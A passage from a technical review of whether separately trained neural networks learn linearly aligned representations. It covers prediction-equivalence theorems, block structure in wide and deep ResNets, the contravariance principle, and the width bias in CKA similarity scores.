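Roeder and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Given the top patch of an image, the networks had to pick the matching bottom patch from a set. The mean canonical correlation between separately trained networks rose strongly with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192, and also rose with the amount of training data.

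Roeder and colleagues always compared 64-dimensional representations, however wide the hidden layers were. This avoids a weakness of most width experiments, in which larger networks can score higher simply because they have more features to correlate. However, all the networks had the same depth, and the wider ones may also have been better at the task.

They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did, as expected from the theorem. But they averaged over all pairs of models, so the result doesn't show whether two large models align better than two small ones.

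### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly linear alignment. Whether they do depends on what "nearly equal" means.

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

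Ordinary training minimises KL divergence, up to a constant. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that the KL divergence between two networks' output distributions can be arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map comes close to relating their features.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, where the class vectors lie on a circle of radius ρ and the features of each class cluster near its vector. In the second network, the classes are shuffled around the circle, and each cluster moves with its vector. Both networks still assign every input to the right class. As ρ grows, both give the right class a probability close to 1 and the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the clusters stay in different orders. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation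 never rose above 0.001.

KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it weights each class by its probability. Suppose one network gives a photograph of a truck the probabilities 0.999 for "truck", 0.0009 for "car" and 0.0001 for "frog", and another network swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log ratio of car to frog is 2.2 in one network and −2.2 in the other. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses those log ratios to identify the features. Making both small probabilities a thousand times smaller would cut the divergence by a factor of a thousand without changing the log ratios.

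The same study looked for this effect in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with the last representation reduced to two dimensions. In one network, the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

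This is good evidence that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently. But the two networks' predictions differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also make such shuffling likely. Each of ten clusters around a circle has only two neighbours, so only some classes can be side by side. With hundreds of dimensions, one cluster can be close to many others at once.

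### A distance that does guarantee alignment

Comparing log probabilities fixes this, because unlikely classes then count as well. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* rescales each class's log probabilities and measures how much the difference between the two networks varies across inputs. Its distance uses the largest such variation over the classes, along with a matching quantity that swaps the roles of classes and inputs. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the features is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. The bound is loose. With two features, it is informative only when ε is below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

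Nielsen and colleagues later found a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the two networks' logits, after shifting the logits so that they average zero for each input. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (M μ)

where d is the logit distance and μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the M directions they use. With 50 features and μ = 0.1, for instance, a squared distance of 1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. If one direction barely affects the logits, μ is close to zero and the guarantee disappears.

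A small KL divergence does bound the logit distance when no class ever has a probability below some τ, but the bound is of little practical use:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 1,000 classes, τ can be at most 0.001, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence about 190,000. The formula then guarantees a squared logit distance under 1 only if the divergence is below roughly 0.000005.

Nielsen and colleagues then trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", some by minimising the KL divergence and others by minimising a logit distance. They averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

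| Data | Student's objective | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

Students with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how well they aligned with the teacher, so matching two networks for accuracy does not determine how well their features will align. Students also lost some of the teacher's linear features. On synthetic pictures of birds, the teacher had learned to represent attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could barely recover these attributes from students trained on KL divergence, though those students identified the species at least as accurately as the teacher.

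The older study compared narrow and wide networks that sorted points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by their angle from the centre. Each network had three fully connected layers and a two-dimensional final representation. Networks of each width were trained from 20 random starts, and only those with more than 90% accuracy were compared. The wider networks had more similar features and closer log probabilities, and both measures varied less between pairs of networks.

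As with the patch-matching networks, the compared representation did not grow with the network. The result suggests that greater width makes networks agree more closely about all the classes, including unlikely ones, and that this agreement forces their features towards a linear relation. The theorem explains why agreement would have that effect, but not why wider networks agree more about unlikely classes. This toy problem is also far simpler than one involving photographs. The accuracy threshold still allows differences in accuracy, since networks at 91% and 99% would both pass. The experiment again did not vary depth.

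### Untangling the classes layer by layer

Another argument does give depth a role. A classifier's last step is linear, so by the last layer the classes must be separable by weighted sums of activations. The classes are not separable this way in the raw pixels, so the layers in between have to make them separable, and a network with more layers can do this in smaller steps. If each step is small, neighbouring layers are almost linear functions of each other.

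In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) measured the untangling with linear probes, their name for linear classifiers that read a single layer. They placed probes after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong.

| Blocks | Channels | Probe error, from first block to last |
|---|---|---|
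| 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The probes averaged each channel over the image, so later probes had more input features. That can't fully explain the drop in error, because the error also fell steadily within each group of blocks, where the number of channels was constant.

Linear separability improves steadily with depth, which is surprising because training directly encourages it only at the last layer. Alain and Bengio call the separability of the middle layers a by-product. A layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives, so the improvement comes from the layers changing the form of that information until a linear classifier can use it.

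These results compare layers within one network, so they don't show that a 100-layer network untangles the classes in smaller steps than a 50-layer one. Extra layers can also do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a connection that let the signal skip the first half. After training, the probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

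Small steps can still add up. If each of L blocks bends the representation by c/L, the total bend can be c, however many blocks there are. Depth could therefore make neighbouring layers of one network nearly linear functions of each other without making the last layer a linear function of the first, or of anything in another network.

### Do deeper networks align better with the labels?

Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied a stronger property than separability. They asked whether the labels lie along the directions in which the features vary most. Write Φ for the matrix of features, one row per input. Its singular value decomposition gives a list of directions uᵢ, each with a singular value σᵢ for how much the features vary along it. With y the vector of labels, their measure is

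alignment(τ) = Σ (uᵢ·y)², over all i with σᵢ ≥ τ

If this sum stays large even for a high threshold τ, the strongest directions in the features account for most of the label. A linear classifier then learns quickly, because gradient descent moves fastest along those directions.

Training raised this alignment at every depth and width Imani and colleagues tried. After training, layers nearer the output were better aligned than earlier ones, the reverse of the order before training. They write in the abstract that more alignment arises from depth, but in the experiments that varied depth, the final alignment did not consistently increase as networks got deeper. They suggest this may be because the networks were plain fully connected ones without shortcut connections, which often gain nothing from extra layers. The evidence that network depth affects alignment is still weak.

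Alignment with labels is also different from alignment between networks. Imani and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, and its features still aligned strongly with those labels. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels resemble each other much less than networks trained on true labels. The two studies used different images and networks, but their results suggest that two networks can each align well with the same labels even if they align poorly with each other.

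Untangling is also selective. In another experiment, Imani and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on an artificial task, then measured how well the features aligned with a related task that used the same inputs in a different role. Alignment rose from layer to layer for the original task but not for the related one. Later layers linearize what the training objective rewards, but not necessarily other properties of the input.

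### Equal steps in residual networks

The most detailed evidence for small steps comes from Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*. In a ResNet, each block adds something to its input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Li and Papyan approximated each Fᵢ near a given input by a matrix Jᵢ, which records how the block's addition changes when its input changes slightly. In trained ResNets, they found four regularities:

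- The representations of one input at successive blocks lie on a straight line, at equal distances.
- The matrices of different blocks act most strongly along the same directions.
- In fully connected ResNets, each matrix has at most as many significant directions as there are classes.
- The largest singular value of Jᵢ, which measures how strongly the block acts, is close to 1/i for block i.

The first regularity follows from the others. With two classes there is a single shared direction u, and block i multiplies the component of the representation along u by 1 + 1/i. The factors are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so a component that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 3, then 4. The rest of the representation stays the same. Each block therefore moves the representation by the same distance in the same direction.

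Under the 1/i pattern, where i is a block's position, the fifth block acts equally strongly whether the network has 10 blocks or 100. A deeper network has additional late blocks, which act more weakly than the earlier ones. The total effect grows with depth, because L blocks multiply the component along u by L + 1.

Straight paths don't make the overall map linear either. A network could move each dial angle t from (t, 0) to (cos t, sin t) in a straight line with equal steps, and the last layer would still not be a linear function of the first. The map would be linear only if different inputs also shared one matrix per block, but Li and Papyan computed their matrices separately for each input.

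If all inputs shared one invertible matrix per block, later layers would be linear functions of early ones. Since early layers align well between networks, late layers would align equally well. Kapoor and colleagues found that alignment falls towards the output, so real networks don't behave that way across the whole representation. The pattern may still hold in the few directions that separate the classes.

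Li and Papyan saw these regularities at several depths and widths and on five image datasets. The regularities disappeared when they removed the shortcut connections, which suggests that architecture matters more than the number of layers. They saw the clearest 1/i pattern in a fully connected network that reached only 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they did not test transformers. They also didn't compare separately trained networks, so it is still unknown whether two ResNets learn matching directions.

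### Simplicity, generalization and interference

Some arguments lack a formal proof but appear often in discussions of AI safety, where linear features would make networks easier to understand and control. Beren Millidge collected several in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a post on the forum LessWrong that he labelled "pretty speculative". He claimed that networks encode meaningful properties as directions in their activations, so that one can add, remove or mix them. He did not mean that the output is a linear function of the input, which is clearly false. His evidence included the success of linear probes, linear maps between different models, and averaging the weights of related models.

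One of his explanations is that networks will tend to find linear encodings if training favours simple solutions and linear encodings are simpler than curved ones. He adds that gradient descent has trouble learning strongly nonlinear functions, and that the usual activation functions are themselves almost linear. Size matters only if the preference for simplicity grows with size, which the capacity argument also requires.

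An explanation based on generalisation leads to a different prediction. Millidge suggests that linear encodings help most when a network is too small to memorise a large and varied dataset. Such a network can't fit its representation to individual examples, so it has to generalise using features that behave the same way across many inputs. On this view, linear features should become more common as a network's capacity falls relative to its dataset.

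One commenter added an argument based on interference between properties. A network may represent many more properties than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of such directions. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, each active property adds a small error to the readings of the others.

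Suppose a property has strength s and the other properties add an error e. A linear reading gives s + e, which is off by e whatever the value of s. A squared reading gives s² + 2se + e². With e = 0.1, the squared reading is off by 0.01 when s = 0 and by 0.61 when s = 3. The commenter suspected that linear encodings are provably the most robust but did not have a proof. The argument is plausible for networks that pack many properties into a layer. It also implies that linear encodings are less necessary in a wider layer, which has more room per property.

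Millidge's remaining argument about size supports the opposite conclusion. Very wide networks move only a short distance from their random starting weights during training, so a linear approximation describes them well. One commenter noted that this approximation is linear in the weights, which is different from having linear features. For example, the function a·sin x + b·cos y is linear in a and b but not in x or y. Another commenter cited evidence that the approximation fails for realistic networks, whose behaviour keeps changing during training in ways it does not capture. Millidge agreed that the specifics of the explanation were bad.

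Other commenters disputed the evidence itself. One pointed to research in which some information about a concept survived attempts to erase it, because the network had encoded part of it nonlinearly. Another called the circumstantial evidence a "non sequitur" and proposed testing directly whether the network's output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input. That would test whether the network is linear from input to output, which Millidge was not claiming. A third argued that researchers find linear structure because linear algebra is the tool they know best. Millidge had listed the same worry himself, and it is the hardest to dismiss. A linear probe can find only linear features, so even many successful probes would not show how much of a representation is nonlinear.

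One commenter reports that, in their own work, the directions that best encoded the same concept 15 layers apart had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The angle between them was therefore more than 60 degrees, an average turn of at least 4 degrees per layer. So a concept can be encoded linearly at every layer, in a direction that changes only slightly from one layer to the next, and still have a quite different direction many layers later.

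### Which arguments predict an effect of depth

The arguments make different predictions about what should happen as networks grow.

| Argument | What it would make linear | Effect of depth | Effect of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal predictions | The relation between two networks' last layers | None | Indirect: capacity can bring predictions closer |
| Untangling in small steps | The relation between neighbouring layers of one network | Smaller steps with more layers | None |
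| Simplicity | Features within one network | None | Positive only if the preference for simplicity grows with size |
| Generalization | Features within one network | None | Negative: favours low relative capacity |
| Interference | Features within one network | None | Negative for width |
| Short distance from the starting weights | The network as a function of its weights | None | Positive for width |

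Only the argument from equal predictions concerns two networks, and it implies that depth should matter only to the extent that it brings their predictions closer together. Two deep networks should align no better than two shallow, wide ones if each pair agrees equally closely about all the classes. The untangling argument is the only one that gives depth a role of its own, but it doesn't establish whether two networks untangle their inputs in the same way. If deeper networks aligned better with each other than shallower ones did, even when their log probabilities were no closer, none of these arguments would explain it.

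## The case that spare capacity lets networks differ

A network with more capacity than its task requires can solve the task in many ways, and two copies trained from different random starts may learn different solutions. On this view, enlarging a network improves alignment only until it has enough capacity for the task. Each layer or unit added after that allows more solutions, so two large networks could be less alike than two small ones, even if the large ones are more accurate. The best evidence comes from image classifiers that are very wide or very deep relative to the amount of training data.

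### What spare units can change

Spare units don't always harm a linear fit. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* classifies the weight changes that leave a one-hidden-layer network's function unchanged. These changes affect the representation only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

Suppose a task needs two uncorrelated features, a and b, of equal variance, and network A has one unit for each. Network B computes the same output from a different set of units.

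| Network B's units | R², A predicting B | R², B predicting A | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copies of a, one of b | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3a and b | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| a, b and an unrelated feature r | 0.67 | 1 | 0.82 |

Copying and rescaling features both lower CKA, but a linear map can undo both changes. It cannot produce the added feature r from a and b, so only adding features reduces linear alignment. Experiments are needed to show whether training adds such features.

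### Block structure in wide and deep ResNets

Nguyen and colleagues trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The deep networks had the standard width and 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers. The wide networks had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. They trained each architecture from ten random initializations and computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within each network.

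When the networks were made deeper or wider, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly the same representations. Nguyen and colleagues called this pattern "block structure". It was mostly in the last two of the network's three stages, and its exact size and position varied with the random initialization. Wide networks without shortcut connections also had it.

Unlike the plain 66-layer network of Kornblith and colleagues, the larger ResNets were more accurate than the smaller ones, so their block structure is not a sign of failed training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.5% with 32 layers to 94.4% with 164. At 38 layers, it rose from 93.8% at standard width to 95.7% at ten times that width.

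Block structure appears when a network's capacity is high relative to its training data, so training on fewer images produced it in narrower and shallower networks too. The harder CIFAR-100 dataset had the opposite effect, and the deep series showed no block structure until it was extended to 218 and 224 layers.

The layers inside a block seem to be largely redundant. Linear probes gained little accuracy from one of these layers to the next, whereas they improved steadily in networks without a block. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of the middle stage but kept the shortcut connections, the networks with block structure lost little accuracy. Even so, units in the block switched between zero and positive values about as often as units elsewhere, so each layer still applied a nonlinear function.

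### How one component can dominate CKA

The cause of block structure is a single principal component that passes through many layers. Principal components are uncorrelated directions in a layer's activations, in order of how much the activations vary along them. Each component gives every input a value, and these values form a pattern across the inputs. Write uᵢ for the i-th pattern in network A, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ for the variance it accounts for. With vⱼ and μⱼ for the same quantities in network B, linear CKA becomes

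CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The formula weights each match between two components by the product of their variances. If the first component of each representation accounts for nearly all of its variance, the formula reduces to approximately (u₁·v₁)², and the other components hardly matter.

For example, suppose each representation has one component with 90% of the variance and ten more with 1% each. One pair of representations might share only the large component, while another pair shares only the ten small ones.

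| Measure | Only the large component shared | Only the ten small components shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| R² of a linear map | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Canonical correlation, mean square | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Layers inside a block are like the pair that shares the large component. Nguyen and colleagues found that nearly the same component explained a large fraction of the variance in each of these layers. When they removed it, the block almost vanished from the CKA scores. Removing the first component from smaller networks changed little.

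### Agreement outside the block and disagreement inside it

Nguyen and colleagues then compared networks of the same design trained from different random starts. In a 38-layer ResNet of standard width, which has no block, the similarity scores between layers of two copies followed almost the same pattern as those within one copy. In wide and deep networks, layers outside the block were still somewhat similar across copies, but layers inside it were very different.

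This is the clearest case of larger networks being less alike, even though they were more accurate. It seems to conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA between copies approached 1 as width increased. A likely explanation is that their networks, which had eight convolutional layers compared with at least 14 in these experiments, were too shallow for a long block to form.

It is less clear what this implies about linear alignment. The scores inside a block mostly reflect one component, and the table above shows that CKA can be near zero even when ten of eleven components match. A linear map would fail to predict the dominant component, which accounts for most of the variance, but it might recover nearly everything else. Nguyen and colleagues did not fit linear maps between networks, so their results establish that the largest component differs, but not that the networks share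 few linear features.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Nguyen and colleagues also compared wide and deep networks that had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, to separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. Layers at the same relative position had similar representations when neither network had a block, but the layers within a block did not resemble any layers of the other network. Networks with similar accuracy could therefore have different representations, and whether they had a block mattered more than whether they were wide or deep.

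Nguyen and colleagues trained 200 ResNets with 62 layers and 200 with 14 layers and twice the width. Mean accuracy was 94.09% for the deep group and 94.08% for the wide group, but the two groups tended to fail on different images. Accuracy on individual images varied much more between these groups than between two groups of the same design.

For ImageNet, they started from a ResNet-50 and enlarged only its third stage, either by increasing the number of blocks from 6 to 17, which gave 83 layers, or by making the stage 2.8 times as wide. The deep version reached 78.00% accuracy and the wide one 77.97%, but their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

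| Group of ImageNet classes | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

These differences are reliable because each group contained at least 50 networks, but they are small. Class-level effects accounted for only 11% of the variation in how the two designs performed on individual images. The result matters mainly for the argument from equal predictions, because wide and deep networks with equal accuracy make systematically different predictions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their last-layer features match. The result doesn't show whether two deep networks agree with each other more than two wide ones do.

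### Where block structure comes from

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component that differs with every random start to a small group of images rather than to noise. Most test images had small values on the first component, but a few, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude larger.

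The dominant images in any one network looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they all had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different random start, they had white ones. In networks trained on slides of lymph-node tissue, they shared a pink background or large dark spots. The images were therefore ordinary, and the shared property was common in the data, but the network responded to them unusually strongly.

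Several tests support this explanation:

- Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, without retraining. The block vanished in all three 164-layer networks they examined, and in one of them removing 1% was enough.
- They filled an entire image with the colour of its top-left pixel. The network that favoured blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to solid blue than to the original photographs, but not to solid white.
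- They varied the colours of the images during training, which reduced the block structure.

The timing suggests that chance determines which property dominates. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component explained most of the variance after only about 30 training steps. The block's outline hardly changed after the twentieth of 300 passes through the data, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. Both the starting weights and the order of the training images seem to affect the result.

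Nguyen and colleagues then tried to stop the first component from dominating by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever that component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty removed the blocks and made networks from different random starts more alike, without reducing accuracy.

| Network and training data | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 164 layers, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
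| 56 layers, 6% of CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 218 layers, CIFAR-100 | 74.1% | 75.1% |

Starting from a network already trained on other data also made copies more alike. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, had the same effect.

The penalty experiment is strong evidence against the simplest version of the spare-capacity view. The networks had the same depth and width with or without the penalty, so large capacity alone did not make them differ. It allowed a difference, which ordinary training happened to produce. The networks also differed over background colour, which is nearly useless for the task because it seldom determines a photograph's class. The follow-up study covers only large networks trained on fairly small datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that much larger and more varied data, as in language modelling,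 need separate study.

### Contravariance: hard tasks and minimal networks

If spare capacity lets networks differ, removing it should make them more alike. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins developed this idea in 2024 as the contravariance principle, while asking why artificial networks resemble brains. Among networks of a given size, fewer can solve a hard task than an easy one, so any two that solve the hard task are more likely to be alike. The name refers to this inverse relation between task difficulty and the number of solutions.

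Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved versions of the principle. Their first theorem concerns two networks, A and B, whose units either replace negative inputs with zero or use a smooth version of that function. It has two main conditions:

1. At two neighbouring layers, a linear map with a constant term carries A's activations exactly onto B's. The comparison uses activations before the nonlinear function, and the map must not lose information.
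2. The task uses the units in question. For a unit that replaces negatives with zero, this means that its input is positive for some examples and negative for others, that the next layer gives its output some weight, and that no other unit switches at exactly the same places.

Each unit puts a kink in the next layer's output where it switches on. A linear map that loses no information can't create or erase a kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places. Each used unit in A therefore has its own partner in B, with the same activation apart from scaling.

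Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can reach a given error. Then

share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m / d

If a task requires at least 400 of a layer's 512 units, then at least 78% of the units have partners. Doubling the width while the task still needs only 400 lowers that minimum to 39%. These figures quantify the spare-capacity view, but they are only lower bounds, so the wider networks could still match completely.

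That theorem assumes linear alignment at two layers and derives the stricter unit-by-unit match. A second theorem shows how the linear alignment could arise. If the last layers align exactly, the earlier layers also align, working backwards one layer at a time. This requires each of those layers to be minimal, which means roughly that no unit duplicates or can replace others. The theorem also excludes certain exceptional combinations of weights, which make up a vanishingly small part of all possible settings.

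This would extend the argument from equal predictions beyond the last layer. Two minimal networks with the same predictions would align at that layer, and the alignment would then spread to earlier ones. In transformers, the unit-by-unit result applies inside each block but not to the residual stream, the running total that each block adds to and passes on. Only linear alignment spreads through the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi suggest this is why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers.

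Real networks never align exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version. For a layer of width d, the share of units that match to accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_k)² / ((1 − θ)² d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, and each L limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step back towards the input. If every L were 1.5, the factor multiplying e² would be about 3,300 after ten layers and 11 million after twenty. The guarantee for early layers could therefore be much weaker in deeper networks, although the exact theorem does not depend on depth.

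### Objections to contravariance

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), which discusses the principle in motor control, objects that a few very different solutions allow more disagreement than many nearly identical ones. This objection also applies to the argument from tasks. The theorems avoid it because they don't rely on counting solutions, but they do so by assuming exact or nearly exact alignment at some layer.

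A more serious problem is that the backward theorem may not apply to the ResNets with block structure, because they were probably far from minimal. They lost little accuracy when Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of them. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real networks are minimal. They also point out that training does not choose weights uniformly at random, so it could favour the exceptional combinations, though they see no reason to expect this.

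There is some experimental support for this. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Harder tasks made separately trained networks behave more alike, but made their weights more different. Park's map experiment also fits, since training on more tasks made models more alike.

### Spreading one layer's features over several

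Two networks of different depths can share features without having matching layers. Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of their first theorem for this case. It assumes that a section of a shallow network aligns linearly with a longer section of a deep one at the start and end of the two sections. Each used unit in the shallow layer then has a single partner in a window of the deep network's layers, and different units may have partners in different layers.

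Suppose a layer of a shallow network has 100 features of equal variance, and a deeper network computes 40 of them in its eleventh layer, 35 in its twelfth and 25 in its thirteenth. If each of these layers linearly encodes only its own share, the best single layer explains 40% of the variance, while a linear map from all three explains all of it. Comparing the networks one layer at a time would make the deep network appear to lack most of the shallow network's features.

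The theorem also requires that no feature is split. A feature is split if no single unit in the deep network matches it but several units together reproduce it. Yamins and Nayebi argue that splitting requires unlikely coincidences in ordinary networks, but not in designs that tie several units together. A linear map could still recover a split feature if the feature is a weighted sum of the units reproducing it, so this condition matters more for matching individual units than for linear alignment.

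Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this kind of stretching in two language models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large, deeper one and measured the relative error:

‖h_large − M h_small‖ / ‖h_large‖

Here h is the residual stream at a given layer and M is the fitted map. The error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If it had added new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

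Similarly, they found that within Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of them while the model read the earlier part of a text had little effect on how it processed later words. These layers seemed mainly to refine the prediction of the next word.

The linear-map result comes from one pair of models, and it identifies which layers match best without showing that any of them match closely. It also concerns whole layers, so it doesn't test the theorem about individual units. Still, it suggests that spare depth and spare width may have different effects. Extra layers that only divide the same computation into smaller steps don't necessarily add features, so two deep networks that use their layers this way could be as alike as two shallow ones. Extra units can't divide up a computation in an equivalent way, though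 they can duplicate useful features.

### When capacity and task difficulty grow together

Those who think capacity makes networks alike can accept nearly all these results and reply that the spare capacity is temporary. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few for a 164-layer network. Developers usually train larger models on more data, which uses up the spare capacity. The experiments with fewer images support this reply, because a network that develops block structure on a small part of CIFAR-10 may have none on the full set.

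Yamins and Nayebi make a similar point in their discussion of contravariance. A model with many more parameters than training examples can still need most of the units in each layer, so a large parameter count does not imply that m is much smaller than d. They add that language models keep improving as developers increase size and data together, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because falling error shows that some of the added units help but not that most are necessary. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring m by removing units or by retraining with narrower layers.

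The two views then differ as follows:

| Change | If capacity makes networks alike | If spare capacity lets them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, same task and data | Alignment rises, then levels off | Alignment can fall once the task fits |
| Harder task, same network | Alignment may rise or fall: fewer solutions remain, but the network may be too small to reach them | Alignment rises while the network can still solve the task |
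| Both grow in proportion | Alignment rises | Little change from capacity, since relative capacity stays the same |
| Task grows faster than the network | Alignment may rise or fall | Alignment rises while the network can still solve the task |

In the simplest version of the spare-capacity view, alignment would be highest near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit its training data.

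A rise in alignment among models that grew along with their training data is therefore weak evidence for either view. The added capacity could have caused it, or the data could have grown faster than capacity and left less capacity spare. The views make opposite predictions only when the task and data stay the same and the networks are equally accurate and already large enough for the task.

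## The case that similarity measures favour larger networks

Both views rely on similarity scores, and many of these scores rise with network size even when two representations are unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić identify two causes. Wide layers score higher by chance, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match.

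### The width bias

Linear CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The diagonal of each table holds each input's similarity to itself, which is always positive, so the two tables agree there whatever the networks represent. When a layer has many unrelated units, any two different inputs produce nearly perpendicular activations, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. Both tables then look like the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1.

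The size of this effect follows from the formula CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). Suppose each network has d units and receives n inputs, and every activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products. It averages zero, but its square averages n. There are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² ≈ nd².
2. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, and the square of that sum averages n² + 2n. The other d(d − 1) entries have squares that average n. Adding these gives ‖XᵀX‖² ≈ nd(n + d + 1).
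3. The same holds for Y, so the denominator is also about nd(n + d + 1).
4. Dividing gives CKA ≈ d / (n + d + 1).

The table gives the chance scores for 1,024 inputs, the number of image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used. In the third column, half the variance of each activation comes from a source that both networks share, so the true CKA is 0.25.

| Width d | Linear CKA, unrelated | Linear CKA, true value 0.25 | Canonical correlation (mean square), unrelated | Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10), unrelated |
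|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The gap in CKA between the related and unrelated networks falls from 0.22 at width 128 to 0.05 at width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues proved that in this set-up CKA tends to 1 as the width grows, however weak the true relationship is.

When two layers have different widths, their chance score is the geometric mean of the chance scores for each width. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an equivalent formula. For example, the base model of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, has 768 dimensions, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B has 3,200. If their activations were random, their CKA on 1,024 inputs would be 0.57. For the giant DINOv2 model (1,536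 dimensions) and LLaMA-65B (8,192), it would be 0.73. A plot of CKA against model size would therefore slope upwards even if none of the models had learned anything.

Real activations are correlated and vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. The formula still works approximately if an effective dimension takes the place of d:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

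where the λs are the variances of the principal components. A layer with 90% of its variance in one component and 1% in each of ten others has an effective dimension of about 1.2, so its chance score is close to zero. The bias is worst in layers that spread their variance over many directions. Gröger and colleagues checked that it matters in trained networks by comparing vision transformers of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images throughout. The score that shuffled data could reach rose with the combined width of the two models (r = 0.88).

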